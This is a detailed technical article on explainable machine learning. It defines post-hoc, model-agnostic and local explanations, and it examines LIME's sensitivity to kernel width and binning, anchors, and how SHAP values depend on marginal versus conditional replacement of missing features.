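# Post-hoc, model-agnostic and local explanations of machine-learning models: definitions, trade-offs and failures

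## When an explanation is made, what access it needs and how much it covers

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray, and predicts a class, a score or a probability. A person can read a small model and see how the input leads to the output, but a large neural network may perform millions of multiplications for one prediction, too many for anyone to follow. Researchers call a model a *black box* when they study it only through its inputs and outputs, because its workings are hidden or too complex to read. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give people an account of what such models do.

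The labels *post-hoc*, *model-agnostic* and *local* recur throughout the field. They often appear together, partly because all three apply to one of the best-known methods, LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which fits a simple model to a black box's outputs near one input. But the labels describe different properties, and many methods have only one or two of them.

### Timing, access and coverage

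A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate step after the model has finished training. The alternative is to train a *glass-box model*, one so simple that its own parts are the explanation. Other writers call such models intrinsically or inherently interpretable. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives linear regression as the simplest case. The training algorithm searches only among weighted sums of the inputs, so a person can always read the weights. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier version of the same book, notes that an analyst can also run a post-hoc method on an already readable decision tree.

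A *model-agnostic* method needs only query access, so it works on any model. Typically it makes *perturbations*, altered copies of an input, and records how the output changes. A *model-specific* method uses the internals of one kind of model, such as the branches of a decision tree. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for methods that don't use internals, because a company can then replace its model and keep the same form of explanation, and can explain in plain words a model that represents words as long lists of numbers. Queries take computing time, though. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) note that perturbation methods work even on a vendor's closed product, but that some need thousands of runs of the model for a single tissue slide.

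A *local* explanation covers one prediction, or the model's behaviour near one input. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs, or in practice often its average behaviour over some data set. A local explanation can stop applying after a surprisingly small change to the input. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, and Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel may give a very different map.

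### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender's model approves an application if income is at least 40, or if income is at least 25 and debt is at most 5 (all in thousands). The model refuses an applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 3.

The full rule is a global explanation because anyone who has it can work out the decision for every possible applicant. An auditor would want this complete coverage. Getting the rule requires reading the inside of the model, which is easy here because the model is a glass box.

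The nearest input that the model would approve is an income of 25 with the debt still at 3. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a changed input (usually the nearest one) for which the model would have decided differently. It is the nearest however one weighs a unit of debt against a unit of income, because every approval requires an income of at least 25. Someone who had never seen the rule could find this input by querying the model with slightly higher incomes until the decision flipped. But the explanation is local, because another applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 6, would gain nothing from one more unit of income and would need to pay off one unit of debt instead.

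The gradient gives the poorest account of the three. For each feature, it measures the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a very small amount. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe the usual reasoning behind it, that an input is important if a small change in it causes a big change in the output. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the output at an income of 24 stays at 0 if income rises by 0.01 or if debt rises or falls by 0.01, so both rates of change are zero. Read as importance, these zeros would mean that neither income nor debt matters, even though one more unit of income secures the loan. Someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 90 gets the same two zeros, so the gradient, though correct, gives the applicant no useful information.

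The output of any decision tree is flat between its thresholds, so gradient methods suit models whose output varies smoothly, such as neural networks.

The phrase "near one input" is incomplete without a distance, as the same applicant's case shows. If income and debt can each change by less than 1, the decision stays the same. If each can change by up to 2, only income can affect the decision. At 3, debt can rise to 6, which is past the limit, so debt matters too. Three analysts who chose these distances would explain the same refusal differently without any of them making a mistake. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), a review for practitioners, lists the difficulty of defining locality among the weaknesses of local explanations.

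### Six methods against the three questions

| Method | Timing | Access | Coverage | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through a decision tree | Built in | Internals | One prediction | The tests that led one input to its answer |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Queries only | One prediction | A simple model fitted to the black box's answers near one input |
| TreeSHAP | Post-hoc | Internals (tree structure) | One prediction | A share of the prediction for each feature, by a rule from game theory |
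| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | Internals (gradients and activations) | One prediction | A heatmap of the image regions that counted towards a class |
| Permutation importance | Post-hoc | Queries only | Whole model | The rise in error when one feature's values are shuffled across a data set |
| Global surrogate | Post-hoc | Queries only | Whole model | A simple model fitted to imitate the black box throughout, then read in its place |

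The three two-way questions give eight combinations, six of which occur. The table shows four of these. A small tree read as a whole is an example of the fifth, since it is built in and global. Gini importance, which adds up how much each feature contributes to the splits inside a random forest (a large collection of trees), is an example of the sixth, since it is post-hoc, model-specific and global. The remaining two combinations, in which an explanation is built in but needs only queries, are impossible because a built-in explanation consists of the model's own parts.

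The access an explanation needs depends on the exact procedure, which a family name such as SHAP can obscure. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both draw on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to calculate *feature attributions*, numbers meant to measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* marks KernelSHAP as model-agnostic but not TreeSHAP, so the common remark that "SHAP is model-agnostic" is false for TreeSHAP.

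Permutation importance is a global explanation, but it covers only the data that the analyst shuffles. If the lender's applicants all earned either less than 25 or at least 40, shuffling their debts would change no decision, and debt would receive an importance of zero. The rule would still contain a limit on debt, which would apply to an applicant with an income of 30.

### Why people run the labels together

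*Model-agnostic* methods are also *post-hoc*, because they work by querying a finished model. Ribeiro and colleagues define model-agnostic explanation as extracting post-hoc explanations while treating the model as a black box. Some post-hoc methods work only on certain kinds of model, though a reader could easily conclude from this definition that they all work on any model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of methods for systems that learn by trial and error, comes close to this mistake when it describes the two distinctions as usually coinciding.

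Post-hoc methods are often not model-agnostic. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023), an attempt to define the terms mathematically, classes all built-in explainers as model-specific, along with some post-hoc ones such as saliency maps. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) divides post-hoc methods into behavioural ones, which perturb inputs and observe outputs, and internal ones, which inspect the representations inside the network. Madsen and colleagues observe that some post-hoc methods have milder requirements, needing only that the model be differentiable, so that its gradients can be calculated, or that the analyst know its training data. In pathology, Innani and colleagues find that most methods are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Grad-CAM, for example, is post-hoc, but a hospital could not run it on a closed diagnostic product because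 it needs access to the network's internals.

Surveys often draw these distinctions as a branching tree, which adds to the confusion because they disagree about the order of the branches. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) splits post-hoc methods into local and global. *Methods Overview* makes that split one level further down, among model-agnostic methods. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) starts from local methods and divides those into model-specific and model-agnostic. Each tree is a reasonable way to arrange chapters but misleading as a description of the methods, since a path through a decision tree is a local explanation that isn't post-hoc, and Grad-CAM is local but not model-agnostic.

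### Disputes over the taxonomy

Innani and colleagues call timing, access and coverage orthogonal, meaning that a method's place on one axis does not determine its place on another. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, disagrees. He examined ten published taxonomies and judged every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. His main example of redundancy is that all model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, so a taxonomy that labels a method model-agnostic does not need to label it post-hoc as well.

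He is right about the implication, and "orthogonal" is too strong a word for axes that leave two combinations empty. But a taxonomy need not drop a question for that reason. We can know that a method is post-hoc without knowing whether it needs the model's internals, and people who lack access to those internals cannot use a method that needs them.

Søgaard argues that the term *post-hoc* is inconsistent because it means "after the prediction" for a local method and "after training" for a global one. Measuring from the end of training in both cases would easily fix this, but his borderline cases are harder to resolve. One involves a probing classifier, a small model that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal representations. If it trains alongside the network during the last pass through the data, it is neither built in nor post-hoc. Madsen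 and colleagues describe newer approaches that are just as hard to classify, including models trained in a way meant to make later explanations of them accurate.

Surveys classify the same methods differently even when they use the same questions. Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys that Søgaard compared, and four of them received conflicting labels. For instance, most of the surveys class LIME as local, but one lists it as both local and global, presumably because an analyst can pool many local explanations into a summary. Søgaard proposes classifying such methods by whether they have to fit something to a representative sample of data. This criterion is precise but has some odd results. For example, a set of test inputs built to expose a model's weaknesses counts as a local method.

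Molnar applies these distinctions less strictly. In *Methods Overview* he takes a linear regression, multiplies each feature's value by its weight and subtracts the average of that product over the data. This gives Shapley values, which most people classify as post-hoc and model-agnostic, but here they come directly from the parts of a glass-box model. *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* (2025) proposes the same three axes and also acknowledges that its categories are not always mutually exclusive.

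Some disagreements are only about words, but they can mislead a reader who moves between fields. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses "post-hoc rationalisation" to describe where an explanation comes from and contrasts it with an "introspective" account of the actual decision process, so the label is close to a criticism. *GFGE* (2026) uses "post-hoc interpretability" neutrally, for the ability to learn something about a trained model through additional analysis, and states that this ability guarantees neither accuracy nor benefit to the user. The meaning of "transparent" varies even more between fields. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compares engineers and legislators to two people describing a car. The engineer thinks of pistons, while the legislator thinks of what a driver needs to know to start, stop and steer.

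Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. These weights are numbers inside some language networks that set how much each intermediate representation counts towards the output. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists them as a built-in explanation. A large weight is usually read as a sign that the word in that position mattered. This reading can be wrong even though the weights are part of the model because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, earlier layers may already have mixed several words into each representation.

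### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, from *plausibility*, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant, "Your debt is too high for your income." This explanation is plausible because that is an ordinary reason for refusing a loan, but it is unfaithful because the model would refuse an applicant with an income of 24 even if they had no debt.

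Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot test its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people decide better does not test it either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights show nothing about how the model reached its answer.

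Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace these to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

The last of these underlies *erasure* tests, which delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes.

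The lender's rule breaks two of the three assumptions. Its contributions are not independent, because debt counts only for incomes from 25 up to 40. It also breaks the first assumption, because a programmer can write the rule as a tree that tests income first or as one that tests debt first, with identical decisions for every applicant. In the income-first tree, our applicant's path reads "income below 40, income below 25, refuse". In the other, it reads "debt at most 5, income below 25, refuse". Both paths report exactly what their own tree computed, yet a test based on the first assumption would count them as wrong because they differ. Model-agnostic methods cannot tell the two trees apart, however many queries they make. This matters if the person asking wants to know how the model calculates, but not if they only want to know how its decisions depend on the inputs.

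Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than simply classify it as faithful or unfaithful. Suppose we use "approve if income is at least 25" as a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in, for the lender's rule. It gives the right decision for everyone with a debt of 5 or less, including our applicant. It gives the wrong decision for anyone who earns between 25 and 40 and owes more than 5, such as the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 6. For real models, how to check faithfulness remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

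### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Under the lender's rule, an income of 25 would have secured the loan, but this does not show that people who earn 25 repay more reliably than people who earn 24, or that a raise would make this applicant a safer borrower.

Lipton retells a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the records, because doctors treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" would be a faithful explanation of the model. But if a hospital took it as a fact about asthma and gave these patients less urgent care, it would remove the treatment that had kept them alive.

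Glass-box models are open to the same error, perhaps more so, because their parts are easy to read as findings. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. *Methods Overview* uses the term "Rashomon effect" for the common situation in which several models predict about equally well but support different interpretations. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model, but they cannot all be correct descriptions of the world.

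Innani and colleagues give pathologists separate terms for two properties of an explanation. An explanation has *causal validity* if the highlighted tissue influences the model's prediction, which an analyst can check by covering that tissue and running the model again. It has *causability* if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding, which takes expert judgement to assess. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the glass slide may have causal validity but lack causability. This is useful to know because it suggests that the model has learned something about slides instead of tumours. When the aim is to learn about nature, explanations can at least supply candidates to test. Madsen and colleagues mention drug discovery, in which researchers use importance scores to pick out stretches of a genome that may be responsible for producing a protein, and then test them in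 the laboratory.

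## LIME and the wolf classifier that looked at snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME as a way for people to decide whether to rely on a single prediction and, after seeing several predictions explained, whether to rely on the model.

### How the method works

Given a model that outputs the probability that a review is positive, LIME explains its prediction for the review "not good" in five steps.

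1. It describes the input in terms that a person can read. For text, LIME uses one entry per word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For an image, each entry stands for a super-pixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and 0 means a grey patch in its place.
2. It makes perturbations by switching random entries to 0. Here the possible versions are "not good", "good", "not" and an empty text.
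3. It queries the black box on each version. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, in that order.
4. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model with few terms to the weighted answers. The coefficients of this surrogate are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

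where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error and an exponential kernel:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a perturbation, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and D is a distance, such as cosine distance for text. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

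The weights in step 4 can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose the four versions of the review appear equally often. If they all count equally, the coefficients are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". If a version's weight halves with every missing word, they are −0.57 and −0.07. The sign for "good" changes because the word raises the model's probability on its own (from 0.5 to 0.9) and lowers it after "not" (from 0.4 to 0.1), but a linear surrogate has only one coefficient for the word.

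Most of LIME's computing time goes to querying the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations, and about 10 minutes to explain one from Inception, Google's image-recognition network.

### The wolf and husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice one. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Inception. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

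They then showed ten test predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students next saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

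| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The large change is good evidence that highlighting a patch of snow gets people to think of snow, but much weaker evidence that LIME would help them find a flaw nobody had planted. Snow covers whole patches of a photograph and is easy to name, and 12 students had already thought of it without seeing an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that super-pixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image. The experiment also did not test whether a busy clinician would spot a subtler flaw.

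The experiment also had no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from seeing the same ten photographs a second time. The students judged only a bad classifier, so their lower trust could reflect either better judgement or a general suspicion of any model whose workings they had seen.

Another experiment in the same paper deals with the second gap. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, compared two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". One was 94.0% accurate on the original test set but only 57.3% accurate on newly collected websites. The other, trained after the removal of many words that would not generalise, was 88.6% accurate on the test set and 69.0% on the websites. Most people used the explanations to pick the classifier that did better on the websites, even though its test accuracy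 was lower. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also worked well, though not as well as LIME. In a separate check that involved no human judgement, LIME found over 90% of the features used by two small, readable classifiers.

### "Local" has no fixed size

The kernel width sets which neighbourhood the explanation describes, and nothing in the black box determines what that width should be. For example, suppose we explain f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0. If we fit a least-squares line over a window from −w to w, weighting every point equally, its slope is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x². These averages are w⁴/5 − w² and w²/3, so the slope is 0.6w² − 3.

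| Half-width w | Slope of the line | R² | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 | Raising x lowers the output |
| √5 (about 2.24) | 0 | 0 | x makes no difference |
| 3 | +2.4 | 0.51 | Raising x raises the output |

R² is the share of the output's variation that the line accounts for. Each of the three lines is the best possible for its window. The function falls from 2 to −2 between −1 and 1 but rises from −18 to 18 between −3 and 3, so people interested in small changes and people interested in large ones should get opposite answers. Reporting either slope as "the local effect of x" without stating the window would be a mistake.

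LIME's weights fade with distance instead of stopping at an edge, but this only moves the width at which the slope changes sign. With the kernel above and perturbations spread evenly along the line, the slope is 1.5σ² − 3, which is negative for σ below about 1.41 and positive above it.

The same thing happens with trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explained a model fitted to wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied the width. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. *BayLIME* (2020) concludes that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings.

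*Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), shows how a feature can vanish from an explanation. It derives LIME's average coefficients for linear models, using a slightly simplified version of the method. The coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, and features that the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality depends on the width and differs between features. For f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, only the second coefficient was zero.

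### What the default settings do to a table of data

For tables of numbers, LIME's default implementation first divides each feature into four bins, each holding an equal share of the training data. To make a perturbation, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a value within that bin. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original, and the perturbation's distance from the original depends only on how many values do not.

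Two inputs that share all their bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If incomes from 20 to 30 formed one bin for the lender's model, the refused applicant, with an income of 24 and a debt of 3, would get the same coefficients as an approved applicant with an income of 26 and the same debt.

The default neighbourhood is also very wide. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features, while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) give it as ¾√d in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the weights, a perturbation that shares no bin with the original still has a weight of 0.51 with the first width and 0.41 with the second, compared with 1 for a perturbation that shares every bin. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default is not truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg view it more favourably,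 because very small widths push every coefficient towards zero and intermediate ones can flip signs. I think the two assessments are compatible, because the default avoids these problems largely by being so wide that it is hardly local.

When the weights are all close to 1, each coefficient is 4/3 of the difference between the model's average output in the input's own bin and its average output over all perturbations. This compares the bin with the rest of the data, so it can differ a lot from the effect of a small change. For example, a model might simply add to its output a feature whose values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four bins, an input just above 0 gets a coefficient of +3.3 and an input just below 0 gets −3.3, although the feature's effect is the same everywhere. With five bins, both inputs fall in the middle bin and get zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this kind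 of test on a linear model with ten features, moving from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

A zero reasonably indicates that this value doesn't push the output above average, but many people would misread it as meaning that the model doesn't use the feature.

### Different runs and a fit score that barely moved

Because LIME samples its perturbations at random, two runs on the same input give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to this noise, while *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists it among LIME's limitations, along with the difficulty of setting the width when there are many features. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, but in their bound, halving the error takes four times as many queries, and narrow neighbourhoods need far more. Stable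 coefficients can still be inaccurate, as with x³ − 3x and w = √5, where a very long run would converge to a slope of zero.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared this noise with the effect of a routine data decision, grouping ages into bins. He trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the forest, he then replaced each person's exact age in the input with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or equal population. He explained the same 120 people under all six conditions, with LIME's own binning switched off, and compared how much age's coefficient changed with how much it changed between two runs on unaltered data.

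LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than this noise in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. The change was 3.2 times the noise for bins of equal width and 1.15 times for bins of equal population. In the other four conditions, someone comparing two single runs could not have distinguished the effect of binning from chance. The attribution from KernelSHAP, the query-only method based on Shapley values, changed by 2.4 to 59 times its own noise across the six conditions. Its noise was about a fifth of LIME's on a common scale. The forest's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

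LIME's median local R², the score that users get by default, stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including the one in which age's coefficient moved most. A steady R² does not show that the explanation is steady, because two different functions can be equally hard to approximate with a line. A typical explanation here fitted about as well as the line with the reversed slope at w = 3 in the cubic example, which had an R² of 0.51. Turning LIME's default binning back on raised the median to about 0.62, but the surrogate then described bins of feature values.

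The experiment covers one data set, one feature and one kind of model. Patel acknowledges that rounding someone's age also changes the forest's input, so some of the change in the explanations may correctly reflect different behaviour. The ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same in every condition and between runs. The instability therefore matters less to people who use LIME to get a shortlist of features than to people who compare the sizes of the coefficients. Patel recommends publishing the variation between repeated runs next to any claim about instability, which requires only some extra computing.

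### Better samples, curved surrogates and error bars

A method called LEMON draws perturbations directly from a ball around the input, whereas LIME draws them from the whole range of the data and gives distant ones less weight. Shrestha and colleagues combine LEMON's sampling with a piecewise-linear surrogate, which can bend at chosen points. They measured error as the gap between a surrogate's predictions and the black box's within the neighbourhood. Averaged over several data sets, models and neighbourhood widths, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's and their own method's was 65% lower. LEMON's surrogate is still linear, so much of the improvement evidently comes from the sampling.

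A closer fit does not show which width to use, because the researcher fixes the width before measuring the error. A closer fit can also make the explanation harder to read. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the surrogate has to be simple but also needs enough capacity to follow the model's local decision boundary. A surrogate that bends could follow x³ − 3x down and up again. Shrestha and colleagues then add up the pieces to get one number per feature, so the reader can't see the bends.

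Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, fit the linear surrogate with Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. Their method, EAGLE, uses this uncertainty to choose which perturbations to query next, favouring those where the surrogate is most uncertain and those near the input. They report more reproducible explanations than those from earlier variants of LIME.

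Error bars would let a user see that two runs disagree only by chance. But Chugh and colleagues' guarantees assume that the black box's answers near the input are linear apart from noise. If they are not, enough queries will still produce narrow error bars around a slope that depends on the neighbourhood's width, as in the cubic example. The error bars cover uncertainty about the slope within a chosen neighbourhood, but not the choice of neighbourhood.

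### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took a different approach to the same problem with *anchors*, which are if-then rules that state where they apply. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of the idea, defines a rule's *precision* as the probability that the model's prediction stays the same when the input is randomly perturbed in a way that satisfies the rule. *Coverage* is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the algorithm as a search for the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a required precision.

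For the refused loan applicant, "income below 25" is an anchor with a precision of 1, because the model refuses everyone with that income, whatever their debt. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 6, "income below 40 and debt above 5" also has a precision of 1. Unlike a LIME coefficient, each rule defines the range of cases it applies to. But an anchor's conditions are only sufficient for the decision, so someone who no longer meets them may still get the same decision. An applicant who raises their income to 25 is no longer covered by the first rule, but the model will still refuse them if their debt is 10.

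In practice, the algorithm estimates precision from samples, so anchors also depend on the choice of perturbations. For text, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default implementation looks for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, which can take a lot of computation. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that, when sampling, LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, while Anchors treats each occurrence separately.

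Broad rules can be hard to find for complicated models. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) tested anchors on three kinds of tree-based model at the default precision threshold of 0.95, which all the anchors exceeded. Their coverage was relatively high for single decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, the most complex of the three.

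The threshold also allows rules that are slightly wrong. Suppose the lender's model refuses 96% of sampled applicants with incomes below 40. Then "income below 40" meets the 0.95 threshold, and the algorithm will select it over "income below 25" because it covers more people. The refused applicant would think they needed an income of 40, when 25 would have been enough.

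## Shapley values for a loan model with correlated inputs

LIME's coefficients depend on a neighbourhood width that the user has to choose. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), which needs no such width. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. But the user still has to choose what the model receives in place of a "missing" feature's value. When loan applicants' incomes, debts and savings are correlated, this choice can determine which features the prediction is attributed to.

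### Sharing out a prediction

Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in total, the *Shapley value* of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i becomes known as well. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known.

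*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a model of disease risk that outputs 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the expected output from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80. Fever contributes 20 in this order and 40 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Cough has the same value. Lundberg and colleagues showed this model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points above the average between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer.

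Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties together, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up:

- Local accuracy: the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its attribution does not fall.

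Consistency rules out some methods that look reasonable. Suppose we change the disease model to add 10 points for a cough, with or without a fever. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. But an older method for decision trees, which follows only the order of the tests in the tree, lowers cough's share from 40 to 25 if the new tree tests for cough first.

The proof takes v as given. Two analysts who calculate v differently can therefore get different Shapley values for the same prediction, even though both sets of values satisfy all three properties.

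### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Most models cannot run with a blank input, so analysts fill in replacement values and average the outputs.

*Marginal* replacement draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

*Conditional* replacement draws them from cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose we know that an applicant's income is 24 and need a replacement for their debt. Marginal replacement may use the debt of someone who earns 200, while conditional replacement uses only the debts of people who earn 24. The two methods give the same result if income and debt are independent.

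Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional formula, but their practical methods assume that the features are independent, which reduces it to the marginal formula. Definition and practice still differ. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the conditional formula, while Patel used the SHAP software's default settings, which compute the marginal version.

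The terminology is also confusing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same names and calculates both versions for prediction tasks on US census data, but it cites some papers as interventional that Chen and colleagues list as observational, and vice versa. Readers of a table of "SHAP values" therefore need to find out which formula produced them.

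### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model's output is x₁, so it ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. We explain the output for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 2.

| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

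The two columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. People with x₂ = 2 have an average x₁ of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and conditional replacement takes this into account. Averaging over the two orders gives

- marginal: φ₁ = (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and φ₂ = (0 + 0)/2 = 0
- conditional: φ₁ = (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1 and φ₂ = (1.8 + 0)/2 = 0.9

The conditional value of 0.9 correctly describes how much an observer could learn about the output from x₂, but not how the model calculates, since changing x₂ never changes the output.

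Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, its marginal value was zero for everyone, but its conditional values were not, and the other features' conditional values shrank. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which unused features the analyst includes.

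Chen and colleagues see conditional values as a way to find features that stand in for a protected characteristic, though they add that a simple analysis of correlations could find them too. If a lender removes the characteristic from its model but keeps such features, conditional values can give the characteristic a non-zero attribution.

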